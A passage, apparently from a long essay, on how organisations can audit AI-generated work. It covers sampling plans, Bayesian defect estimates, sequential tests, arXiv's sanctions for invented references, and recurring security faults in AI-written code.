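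The costs of separate errors also can't simply be added together when many artifacts support one decision. Suppose the company relies on 100 summaries to decide whether to buy a competitor, and one or more errors would make it overpay by $100,000. At a 1% defect rate, the chance of at least one error is 63%. The first check reduces the expected loss by only $370, because it helps only if the other 99 summaries are right. The last check reduces it by $1,000. A partial audit is therefore poor value, and the company should read all 100. If the work rests on a shared assumption, as in the ten safety papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine, even a full audit won't help unless someone tests the assumption itself.

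### Producing the work again

AI-generated work is often cheaper to replace than to check. Suppose a new summary costs $1 and the corrected template has a 1% defect rate. At $500 per defect, each replacement has an expected cost of $1 + 0.01 × $500 = $6. If 30% of the old summaries are defective, leaving one in place has an expected cost of $150 and checking it costs $10, so replacement is the cheapest choice. But if only 1% are defective, leaving one in place has an expected cost of $5, which is $1 less than replacing it.

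New summaries may repeat the old fault. If the error came from the model and not the template, each replacement may also have a 30% chance of being wrong, which would make its expected cost $151. The company should therefore produce a few new summaries and read them before it replaces 2,000. It should also keep the old summaries that someone has properly checked and found correct, since their replacements would be unchecked.

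A model that has invented a reference may fail again when asked to correct it. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that all of them made up citations, at rates from 14% to 95%. When asked whether a citation was valid, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher who asked one of these models to replace a false reference and then confirm the replacement could easily have ended up with another false one. Newer models that look references up should do better, but it is worth testing them on a few cases first.

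### The auditor's presumption

All these calculations need probabilities. An organisation that has none it trusts can instead use a presumption, which assigns the burden of proof.

Financial auditors presume that an error is typical. ISA 530 requires an auditor to have a high degree of certainty before calling one an anomaly, and the Australian standard from the AUASB has the same rule.

Classifying an error as an anomaly can decide the outcome of an audit. Suppose an auditor samples 100 of 10,000 similar invoices and finds two overcharges, of $300 and $200. The auditor has to *project* the errors, which means using the sample to estimate the total error in all 10,000 invoices. Each sampled invoice stands for 100, so the estimate is $50,000. If the $300 error is an anomaly, the auditor projects only the $200 error and adds the $300 once, for a total of $20,300. With a tolerable limit of $40,000,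 the accounts pass only if the auditor treats the $300 error as an anomaly.

That gives everyone involved a reason to treat errors as anomalies. Most errors have something unusual about them, such as a temporary clerk or a busy week, so a motivated auditor could explain them away one at a time. Reviewers of AI-generated work face the same temptation, since they can easily write "the model just slipped" in a log.

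An auditor can presume that an error is typical without having to check everything. The auditor projects the error and compares the result with the tolerable amount. If the total is comfortably below that amount, the auditor can stop. If it is above, the auditor can ask management to investigate or can extend the tests. This limits the checking even if a critic is right that some AI errors are isolated and that near-certainty takes too much work to establish for every blurred scan.

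Even under the presumption, if an auditor divides the population into groups and samples each one, the results for a group apply only to that group. An auditor who grouped the summaries by template would therefore project an error in one template's sample onto that template's 2,000 summaries, but not onto the other 8,000.

For the contract company, "a high degree of certainty" could mean a small remaining probability of a shared cause. Ten clean summaries from the template are enough if the fault would spoil 30% of them. If it would spoil only 5%, the company would need 59 clean summaries to lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.01.

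### arXiv's one-strike rule

arXiv, the archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, adopted a much harsher presumption in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced it in a post that 404 Media quotes. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors didn't check what a language model wrote, Dietterich argued, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Such evidence includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes. Offenders get a one-year ban, and afterwards a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will.

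Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a slightly milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). After the year's suspension, authors can ask for reinstatement. Depending on the reason they were suspended, arXiv may require peer-reviewed work first, and it typically lifts this restriction after three such papers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, but it won't suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member posted a bad paper.

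Unlike the ISA presumption, which concerns how common an error is, arXiv's concerns whether anyone checked the work. An invented reference takes seconds to look up. If it is still there at submission, the authors probably didn't look up the other references either, and they may have been no more careful with the data. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), David Sanders, a biologist who investigates research misconduct, asks why authors who won't do such an easy check should be trusted to have scrutinised their data.

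Organisers of two AI conferences have reasoned similarly. ICLR (2025) warned that careless use of language models often produces false claims as well as invented references. ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, reasoning that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. Its executive later decided that the affected papers must go through normal resubmission.

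The organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, took the opposite view when outsiders found invented references in its 2025 papers. They told Fortune (2026) that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. Jessica (2026) describes a similar case in *Machine learning research is not serious research*. Just before a deadline, a friend gave a model a full set of correct citations to reformat, and the model added a non-existent paper with the friend listed among its authors.

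Jessica still favours strictness because references are part of a paper's evidence, and a conference that tolerates a little invented evidence encourages authors to risk including it. On this view, it doesn't matter how likely the rest of the paper is to be right. Jim Miller, an economist whom Grove interviewed, compares an invented reference to driving 3 mph over the limit and thinks it deserves the equivalent of a speeding ticket. He thinks citing a real source for a claim it doesn't contain is much worse, because an invented source is so easy to spot.

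Others doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that arXiv would have to judge thousands of papers a year and answer the appeals. If it punished only a few, authors would have little reason to change their habits.

False accusations are another risk. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of the citations in a set of survey papers led to no identifiable work. Of the 939 citations that the first version had flagged, İlter traced 731 to the papers' source files, and none of those was invented. Most were real works whose identifiers the software had garbled. This is a good reason to require indisputable evidence and human confirmation. At least three people examined every paper that ICLR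 (2026) flagged for its references, and authors could appeal.

Much of this dispute is about deterrence, which hardly matters to a company auditing its own files. Rejecting a paper also takes arXiv little work because the authors have to repair it, whereas the contract company would have to replace its own summaries.

If the company learns that a check was skipped, it can estimate how many more defects to expect. Suppose its 1% defect rate assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the model's errors, so the model gets 5% of summaries wrong. If one reviewer approved 400 summaries without reading them, the company should expect 20 defects among them instead of four. Leaving those in would cost $10,000, while reading all 400 summaries costs $4,000. But work that other reviewers approved is no more suspect than before. Similarly, an invented reference shows that nobody checked that reference, but it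 is much weaker evidence about an experiment that another author ran.

### Whether invented references predict other faults

Dietterich's inference is partly testable, because if it holds, invented references should be more common in papers with other faults. The best evidence comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons.

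This ratio approximates the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Suppose one paper in ten has a serious fault, and an invented reference is 4.5 times as likely in those papers as in the others. Finding an invented reference then raises the odds of a serious fault from 1:9 to 4.5:9, or a probability of one in three. That is more than enough to justify reading the whole paper carefully, though two in three such papers would have no serious fault. The calculation is rough because a moderator's rejection is only a proxy for a serious fault.

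Citing retracted work is a related fault, and it gives a similar result. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed 10.5 million biomedical papers. Those that cited already retracted work had about three times the odds of later being retracted themselves, compared with other papers from the same journal and year. But only 2.3% of non-review papers with five or more such citations were later retracted. The true share with serious faults may be higher, because journals don't retract every bad paper. The study concludes that these citations are a useful flag but not a sufficient test.

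How strongly one invented reference predicts more in the same paper varies between collections. İlter's corrected audit found 13 invented references among 9,281 in 50 survey papers, with seven in one paper and four in another. A reader who came across one of the 13 at random would find about four more in the same paper on average, compared with roughly 0.3 if they were evenly spread. One of those two papers also had the most wrong identifiers in the collection. The clustering seems weaker in biomedical papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues counted 4,046 invented citations in 2,810 papers, an average of 1.4 per affected paper. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that most of the growth was in papers where no more than a tenth of the references were untraceable.

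None of these studies compared the data or proofs in papers with invented references against those in similar papers without them. A good place to start such a comparison would be the nearly 300 language-research papers in which *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references. That study did not assess the papers' quality.

A clean reference list is also weak evidence that the rest of the work is sound. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. In 47 of these cases, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. Looking up the references would not have exposed any of these errors.

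### Which response fits which evidence

The dollar figures below use the contract company's 2% break-even rate and assume a checker who finds every defect.

| What the organisation knows | Response | At the contract company |
|---|---|---|
| The cause was isolated, or clean checks have made a shared cause very unlikely | Repair the one artifact | One contract had a blurred scan, and the rest of its batch is right |
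| A shared cause is possible, and most of the harm can wait for a few results | Read some of the suspect set before deciding | 10 to 59 summaries from the template, for $100 to $590 |
| The expected defect rate is above break-even in the suspect set but not elsewhere | Audit the whole suspect set | Several wrong notice periods turn up in the template's sample, so staff read all 2,000 summaries |
| The expected defect rate is above break-even everywhere | Audit everything | The same error turns up often under several templates |
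| A miss could be catastrophic, or any error would spoil one large decision | Audit everything that could do this harm, without sampling first | 100 summaries support the purchase of a competitor |
| Nobody recorded which artifacts the cause could have reached | Sample the whole body of work, or audit all of it if the harm is severe | Staff can't tell which template produced which summary |
| A review never took place | Treat everything it should have covered as unchecked | Staff read the 400 summaries that one reviewer approved unread |
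| Tests show that the cause is gone, and new work costs less than checking the old | Withdraw the affected work and produce it again | New summaries from the corrected template, at an expected $6 each instead of $10 |

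## Drawing the audit sample

Before the contract company reads a sample, it has to decide how many summaries to read, which ones, and what result would let it stop. Military inspectors faced much the same decisions during the Second World War.

### Acceptance sampling

The US military couldn't test every bullet it bought, because testing uses up the bullet, but testing none could lead to failures in battle. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes the compromise that Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised. An inspector tests a random sample from a *lot*, a group of items made under similar conditions, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result.

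A simple plan has two numbers. The *sample size*, n, is the number of items to check. The *acceptance number*, c, is the largest number of defective items allowed in the sample for the lot to pass. If the defect rate is p and the lot is large, the chance of finding no defects is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance of passing when c = 0. Setting c = 1 adds np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance of finding exactly one defect. An *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of passing against the true defect rate. The table gives points on the curves of three plans.

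| True defect rate | 59 checks, no defects allowed | 93 checks, 1 allowed | 181 checks, 4 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three plans pass work with a 5% defect rate only one time in twenty, but they differ widely in how often they reject better work. At the company's expected defect rate of 1%, the plan with the smallest sample rejects the work 45% of the time, while the plan with the largest rejects it only 4% of the time.

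The first plan is a *zero-acceptance plan*, in which a single defect fails the lot. It needs the smallest sample to rule out a given defect rate, and it suits faults that rarely occur by chance. If ordinary slips make the notice period wrong in 1 summary in 1,000, a sample of 59 will contain no wrong notice periods 94% of the time. But if the company counts every kind of defect, the same plan will raise a false alarm nearly half the time.

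Many published tables list sampling plans by *acceptance quality limit*, which ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, the main international standard, defines as the "worst tolerable quality level". According to the standard, lots this bad may pass fairly often, so passing a plan with a 1% limit doesn't show that fewer than 1% of the items are defective. NIST also notes that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality.

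ISO's standard, which descends from the US military's MIL-STD-105, also has rules for changing plans as results come in, which SQC Online charts in *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. If two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the inspector moves to *tightened inspection*, which makes passing harder. Five passes in a row restore the normal plan. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the producer improves the process. After a long good record, the inspector can use a lighter plan until a lot fails. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, notes that the new edition also lets inspectors skip some lots after ten good ones in a row, checking a random two in five.

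These rules are useful for AI work that keeps arriving. Suppose the company checks ten summaries from each new batch and fails the batch if any is defective. If a template suddenly starts spoiling 30% of its summaries, 97% of its batches will fail, so tightened inspection will usually begin after two batches. But at an ordinary defect rate of 1%, about 10% of batches will also fail, and after one such failure there is a one-in-three chance of another in the next four batches. To avoid frequent false alarms, the company would need to check a larger sample and allow more defects in it.

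The rules in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) are less useful for 10,000 finished summaries because they assume a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. The standard tells inspectors to treat different processes separately, but the company has a single set of summaries made with five templates and perhaps two model versions. The standard also relies on "economic and psychological pressure" to make producers improve. Rejecting a batch won't improve a language model's work, although it might lead the person who maintains the template to do better work.

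The standard also treats the number of defects in a sample as binomial, which assumes that each item fails independently at the same rate. Correlated errors can violate this assumption, but random selection largely solves the problem. If the company draws individual summaries at random from all 10,000, each draw has the same chance of finding a defect, however the defects are distributed. The problem returns if the company takes several summaries from the same batch, because their errors may be correlated.

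### How many clean checks are enough

To show with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below p, the company needs a sample so large that a rate of p would leave it clean no more than 5% of the time. This means that (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to the 299 clean checks that the company needed for its corrected template. Dividing 3 by p gives a good approximation.

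The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on the company's starting beliefs, so it isn't the same as the 95%. With a = 1 and b = 99, the company initially put the chance of a rate above 1% at 37%, and 299 clean checks reduce that to just under 2%.

The formula assumes a very large body of work. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* distinguishes sampling to judge one finite lot from sampling to judge the process behind a series of lots. When judging one finite lot, each check leaves fewer unread items that could be defective, so fewer checks are needed than the formula gives. The difference is small for 10,000 summaries, where 294 clean checks are enough instead of 299. In a batch of 50, ruling out five or more defects takes 22 clean checks instead of 29.

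If the checker finds only a share s of the defects, s × p replaces p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sp)

A checker who finds half the defects needs 598 clean checks to rule out a 1% defect rate. But if the company only wants to know whether more checking is worth the money, the number of clean checks needed doesn't depend on the checker's sensitivity, s. Checking breaks even at a defect rate of c/(sL), where c here is the cost of a check and L is the loss from a missed defect. At that rate, the checker finds defects in a share c/L of the summaries, or 2%. Ruling this out takes 149 clean checks, though a less sensitive checker may leave more defects behind.

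In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to plan an audit of tests of AI agents. They asked how many records of an agent's work they would have to read, without finding a flaw, to rule out a flaw rate of 5%.

| Share of flaws the checker finds | Mohl and colleagues' figure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
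| 100% | more than 59 | 59 |
| 80% (assumed for people) | about 75 | 74 |
| 50% (assumed for AI scanners) | about 120 | 119 |

The calculation leaves out false alarms because it assumes that a person confirms every flaw before it counts. For a stricter limit of 2.5%, the paper gives 99 checks for a checker who finds every flaw and 199 for one who finds half, but the formula gives 119 and 239. The paper's lower figures match a limit of 3%, so anyone who uses them for a 2.5% limit will check too little.

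Measuring a defect rate usually takes more checks than ruling out a high one. Mohl and colleagues suggest a sample of about 200, which would put the estimate within 5 percentage points of a true rate below 10%. That margin is far too wide for the company to tell whether its rate is 1% or 3%.

### Long documents with few errors

Sampling can also take place inside one artifact, as when an editor checks 5 of the 80 claims in a long report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how far such a check should raise the editor's trust in the whole document. Suppose an unreliable document has n claims, of which f are false, and the editor checks b of them at random. The chance that it passes is

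q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If the editor starts with a probability r that the document has no errors, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean check:

P(reliable | pass) = r / (r + (1 − r)q)

Bańka and Chudziak tested a five-claim check on documents assembled from claims already labelled true or false. They started with even odds that a document was reliable and put two false claims in each unreliable one. When documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of unreliable ones that passed rose from 22% to 88%. The probability that a passing document was reliable fell from 82% to 53%, barely above the 50% they started with.

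To reach 80% confidence, the editor would have to check 5 claims in a 10-claim document or 40 in an 80-claim document. To reach 90%, the editor would have to check 7 or 53. The probability fell much less, from 82% to 76%, when a fifth of the claims in every unreliable document were false. A partial check is therefore least informative about a long document with only a few errors, which is what a good model tends to produce.

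A sample with no defects can rule out a high rate of errors, but not a small number of them. If even one false claim would make the report unusable, the editor has to read 95% of the claims to have a 95% chance of finding a single false claim.

Bańka and Chudziak say that real documents may contain correlated errors, which their experiments left out. If a shared cause usually produces either many false claims or none, a clean random check is more reassuring than their examples with few false claims suggest. A clean check is less reassuring if the false claims sit together in one section and the editor reads five consecutive claims from another.

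### Spreading the sample across batches

For convenience, the company might read six whole batches, which also comes to 300 summaries. How much this tells it depends on ρ, the strength with which defects in the same batch go together. If σ² is the variance of one summary's score (1 for defective, 0 for good), the total score of m summaries from one batch has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

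Independent summaries would have only the variance mσ². The ratio between the two is the *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.1 and whole batches of 50, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 300 summaries provide as much information as 300/5.9, or about 51, independent checks. The company would pay $3,000 for information it could get from about $510 of independent checks.

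Taking one or two summaries from each of the 200 batches avoids most of this loss. With two from half of the batches and one from each of the others, the design effect is about 1.07, so 300 checks give as much information as about 281 independent checks. Even that figure is too low, because the formula allows for unsampled batches that might be quite different, and here every batch is sampled.

If two of the 200 batches are entirely ruined, a sample of six whole batches has a 6% chance of including at least one of them. A random sample of 300 individual summaries has a 95% chance of containing a defect. Checking one summary from each batch is certain to expose both ruined batches, and costs $1,000 less than either of the other samples.

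Mohl and colleagues suggest that assuming independence may make confidence intervals too wide when a benchmark's tasks are highly correlated. But the design effect implies that, for any sample that takes related items together, the same assumption will make the interval too narrow and the auditor too confident.

Reading several summaries from a batch can still make sense if starting on a batch is expensive, perhaps because someone has to retrieve its source files from an archive. If opening a batch costs B and each check costs c, the most efficient number per batch is

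m = √((B/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.1 and costs of $10 per check and $40 per batch, this gives six summaries per batch. The company also needs to check at least two summaries from some batches to estimate ρ.

### Dividing the work into strata

A *stratum* is a part of the body of work that an auditor samples separately. The company could sample each template by itself, separate the summaries made before a model update from those made after it, or group together the contracts where an error would cost the most.

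Dividing the work by template doesn't automatically make a fault easier to find. Suppose one unknown template fails on 5% of its contracts. Checking 59 summaries from each of the five templates gives a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, and a random sample of 295 summaries gives the same chance. Dividing the work helps when the company has a reason to check one template more heavily. If it already suspects the right one, checking 59 summaries from that template gives the same 95% chance with a fifth as many checks.

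If the company samples one stratum more heavily, it can't just pool the results. Suppose it finds 10 defects in 100 summaries from the suspect template and none in 100 from the other four templates. The pooled rate is 5%, but the suspect template produced only a fifth of the work, so the estimate for all 10,000 summaries is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0%, or 2%.

Each model version should also be a separate stratum. If the supplier updated the model after 24 of the suspect template's 40 batches, a sample in proportion to size would take 60% of its checks from before the update. An auditor who suspects the new version should take more than 40% of the checks from the 16 later batches.

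The cost of a missed defect can matter more than the defect rate. Suppose a defect missed in any one of 200 of the contracts would cost $5,000. Reading a contract costs $10, so the break-even defect rate for this group is $10/$5,000, or 0.2%. The expected rate is 1%, so the company should read all 200. This would cost $2,000 and should prevent about $10,000 in losses.

If every stratum needs its own clean result, each additional division makes the audit more expensive. Five templates, two model versions and two levels of consequence make 20 strata. At 59 checks each, they would take 1,180 checks and cost $11,800. It is better to divide the work only where the suspected cause or the consequences of an error justify it.

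### Sampling in stages

An auditor may want to stop early after finding no defects in the first 50 checks, or continue after finding a few. *Double sampling* allows for this by setting the rules before the first check. SAS describes a plan with three possible results after the first sample: accept the lot, reject it, or draw a second sample and decide based on the combined total.

For example, the company could read 61 summaries and pass the work if none is defective. If exactly one is defective, it reads another 61 and passes the work if all of those are clean. Otherwise, the work fails. At a true defect rate of 5%, the work passes just under 5% of the time, as it does with the single sample of 59. At a true rate of 1%, it passes 72% of the time instead of 55%, and the company reads about 81 summaries on average.

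If the company improvises the second stage by reading until it gets 59 clean summaries in a row, that run doesn't justify announcing that the rate is below 5%. The test allows only one chance to pass, and reading on gives the company many. Even with a true rate of exactly 5%, a run of 59 will appear after about 390 checks on average.

The same thing happens with ordinary significance tests. They usually report a p-value, the chance of results at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who looks at the p-value after every observation and can continue indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

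*Anytime-valid tests* keep their error rate however often the auditor looks. One way to build them is to treat the audit as a series of bets. The company starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that its defect rate is 2% or more. It might bet as if the true rate were 0.5%:

- Each clean summary multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015.
- Each defect multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.

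If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, so the game is fair. At higher rates, the company should expect to lose. So if the rate is 2% or more, the company's chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, even if it looks at the stake after every check. It can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches $20 and reject the claim that the rate is 2% or more with 95% confidence.

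If the company finds no defects, it can stop after checking 198 summaries, compared with 149 in a sample of fixed size. If it finds one defect, it needs 290 checks in total. It could reduce the 198 to 149 by betting that there are no defects at all, but the first defect would then reduce its stake to zero, and it could not continue the test.

Zhou and colleagues use such bets to let an auditor choose each case based on earlier results. They test two claims at once: that the AI system performs acceptably in every sizeable group of cases, and that the auditor's search will find a group where it doesn't. Evidence against the first claim exposes a weakness, while evidence against the second means that the system has passed this particular search. The auditor must also decide in advance the minimum number of checks required before the system can pass.

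Zhou and colleagues tested an AI system that reads clinical notes for information about patients' lives, such as housing, substance use and safety. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the human labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. The overall figure met the 83% that Zhou and colleagues had set as acceptable, although some categories fell far below it.

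The automated auditor had no access to the categories. It used the content of each query to predict where the system would do worst, and updated its predictions after every check. It increasingly sampled the weak categories, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. The most adaptive version of the test detected the weakness most often and with the fewest checks, apart from an auditor that was told in advance which categories were weak.

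A pass means little if the search was poor. In a separate experiment with planted weaknesses, sampling plans fixed in advance often passed a flawed system because they rarely tested its weak spot. An adaptive search, like any check that starts with the riskiest work, can't estimate the average defect rate. The company can use one to look for a faulty template, but it needs a separate random sample for its forecast.

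### Auditing until the evidence permits stopping

Some US election officials use a similar test to check machine counts. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they compare the reported result with randomly drawn paper ballots. They set a risk limit, such as 5%, which is the largest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong winner. They then draw ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough to meet that limit. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand.

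In a common version for two candidates, if the reported winner got 60% of the vote, each ballot for the winner multiplies the stake by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the reported share is correct, the stake reaches 20 after about 150 ballots on average. Closer results take more ballots, about 3,800 if the winner got only 52%.

An organisation can audit AI work in the same way, by checking all of it unless a strong sample comes back clean. This prevents a manager from stopping because the budget has run out and calling the result a pass.

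For the contract company, the method is expensive if the true rate is close to break-even. With the bet described above, ruling out a 2% rate takes about 370 checks on average if the true rate is 0.5%, but roughly 2,500 checks, costing $25,000, if it is 1%. Election officials accept such costs because they can't put a price on declaring the wrong winner. The company has a dollar figure for its errors, so it can use looser limits based on expected cost. A risk limit makes more sense when the errors would harm other people, or when a regulator requires proof.

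### A plan for the 10,000 summaries

The company suspects that one template fails with the new model version, a combination that produced 16 batches of 50 summaries. Before anyone opens a summary, the company writes down what counts as a defect, lists every summary with its template, model version and batch, and sets the limits below. A random number generator chooses which summaries to check, so that reviewers can't favour short contracts. Reviewers record every check, including those that find no defect.

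| Step | What to read | Limits set in advance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 200 contracts where a missed defect would cost $5,000 | None | $2,000 |
| 2 | 4 summaries from each of the 16 suspect batches, 64 in total | If any has a wrong notice period, read all 800; otherwise go to step 3 | $640 |
| 3 | 1 summary from each of the other 184 batches | 0–2 defects: stop. 3–8: go to step 4. 9 or more: read all 9,200 | $1,840 |
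| 4 | 1 more from each of those 184 batches | 8 or fewer defects in steps 3 and 4 together: stop. 9 or more: read all 9,200 | $1,840 |

Step 3 goes ahead whatever step 2 finds, because the two steps test for different things. Step 2 is a zero-acceptance test for the original fault, so a single error fails the sample. If the template gets the notice period wrong in 5% of the suspect summaries, step 2 has a 96% chance of catching at least one. Ordinary slips would cause a false alarm about 6% of the time. Step 2 would miss a fault that affects only 1% of the summaries about half the time, but that would leave just eight bad summaries.

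Steps 3 and 4 look for defects of every kind in the rest of the work. Their limits come from the updating formula with a = 1 and b = 99. Nine defects in 368 checks give an expected rate of 10/468, or 2.1%, which is just above break-even, while eight give 1.9%. This forecast depends only on the starting values and the numbers of checks and defects, so calculating it twice doesn't make it less valid.

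If the true rate in those 184 batches is 1%, the company stops after step 3 about 72% of the time and reads everything only about 1% of the time. If the true rate is 4%, it wrongly stops about 5% of the time. Mistakes are more common near 2%, but there the two decisions cost almost the same. (Taking out the 200 most expensive contracts lowers the average loss on the others to about $408 and raises their break-even rate to about 2.5%, so the limits err slightly towards checking.)

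The company shouldn't rely on the counts alone. A wrong notice period in step 3 would suggest that the cause extends beyond the 16 suspect batches, even if it is the only defect there. Two defects in step 3 could mean two ruined batches, so whenever a reviewer finds a defect, someone should also read other summaries from the same batch.

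## Searching for the same fault elsewhere

The company's plan for its 10,000 summaries relies on random samples, which can catch faults nobody has thought of. Once it knows that a template turned "three months" into "30 days", the company can also search for that particular mistake, and software can do most of the searching.

Searching for the same fault finds more defects per dollar than random reading, but people easily misread the result. Suppose the search flags 64 summaries and a reviewer confirms that 41 of them are wrong. The 64% hit rate measures how precise the search is. Applying it to all 10,000 summaries would predict 6,400 defects, but the company has learned only that there are at least 41. If the search flags nothing, the fault may still be present in a form it doesn't match.

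### Do defects cluster?

Software engineers have evidence that faults cluster in a few places. *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) counted faults in the modules (separately maintained parts) of two releases of a telephone switching system. Andersson and Runeson repeated the study in 2007 on three consumer-product projects. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) repeated it again on five releases of an Ericsson mobile exchange. The table covers faults that testers found before release.

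| Study | Modules per release or project | Faults in the worst 20% of modules | Code in those modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 140 and 246 | 60% | 30% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 45 to 90 | 63–70% | 25–39% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 71 to 302 | 63–80% | 23–32% |

The last column shows that differences in size can't fully explain why some modules have more faults than others. In Fenton and Ohlsson's data, the worst fifth of modules had 3.5 times as many faults per line as the rest. In the five Ericsson releases, the ratio was between 4 and 13, and the correlation between a module's length and its number of faults was at most moderate (0.49 in the release where it was highest).

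Chance can also produce apparent clusters. If the contract company's 100 expected defects fell at random across its 200 batches, the worst 20% of batches would contain about 61 of them, which looks just like Fenton and Ohlsson's result. The telephone data are more convincing because they contain far more faults per module. If the 5,369 faults in one Ericsson release fell at random across its 302 modules, the worst 20% of modules would contain only about 27% of them.

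Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005) avoided the problem of chance by choosing the suspicious files in advance. They used each file's code and its history of faults and changes to predict how many faults it would have in the next release. They tested this on two industrial systems, with 17 and 9 releases. The 20% of files with the highest predictions contained 83% of the faults later found. When they ranked the first system's files by predicted faults per thousand lines, the top 20% contained 62% of the faults, in much less code. File size therefore explains some of the clustering, but much of it remains after accounting for size.

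However, a place where people have already found many faults isn't always the best place to look for more. In Fenton and Ohlsson's two releases, the modules with no faults after release had contained 93% and 77% of the faults found before release. Both replications found the reverse, with figures between 2% and 36%. Differences in testing effort might explain the disagreement, since thorough testers find many faults in a module and leave few behind. The contract company should therefore search the unread work near a defect, since a batch that reviewers have already corrected line by line may now have the fewest faults.

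### Weaknesses that AI-written code repeats

Human programmers wrote all that software. The closest equivalent for AI is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). Deng, Fan and Meng randomly sampled 200 applications from a collection of 984 publicly running web applications written almost entirely by AI agents. AI auditors proposed security faults, and two people had to agree that each one was exploitable before it counted. They confirmed 1,186 faults, and 91% of the applications had at least one.

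Larger applications had more vulnerabilities in total but fewer per line of code. Those with more than 20,000 lines had 12.4 on average, compared with 2.1 in those with 5,000 lines or fewer. Per thousand lines, the large applications had 0.22 and the small ones 0.85, so an auditor who pays by the line would find almost four times as many vulnerabilities for the same money in the small applications. One possible reason is that even a small application needs a login page and a permission system.

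Deng and colleagues traced the vulnerabilities to eight recurring failure modes. More than half came from security rules that the user never stated and the agent didn't apply, such as checking permissions on the server. To test whether the faults would recur, they took 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the fault, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each request three times under each of eight setups, which varied the model, the prompt and the agent's security instructions. The fault returned in 434 of 1,680 runs, or 26%. Adding a request for production-ready code lowered the rate to 11%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 46%.

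Half of the 70 faults recurred under at least three setups. If an organisation finds such a fault in one project, it has good reason to search other projects for it where an agent built the same feature.

A fault can also recur across different kinds of application. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, ran automatic scanners on 1,050 programs from six models. They scored how consistently a feature, such as a login form, came with the same weakness. The scores ranged from 28% to 46% within one kind of application and from 42% to 59% across different kinds, and every model scored higher across kinds than within one. The scanners raise some false alarms, but the result is a reason not to limit a search to projects that resemble the first one.

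Different tools also leave out the same things. In December 2025, the security company Tenzai gave five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) identical instructions for three web applications. The researchers' own summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026) counts 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 results, one more than early reports gave. None of the tools reliably added three standard protections:

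- a defence against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests in the visitor's name
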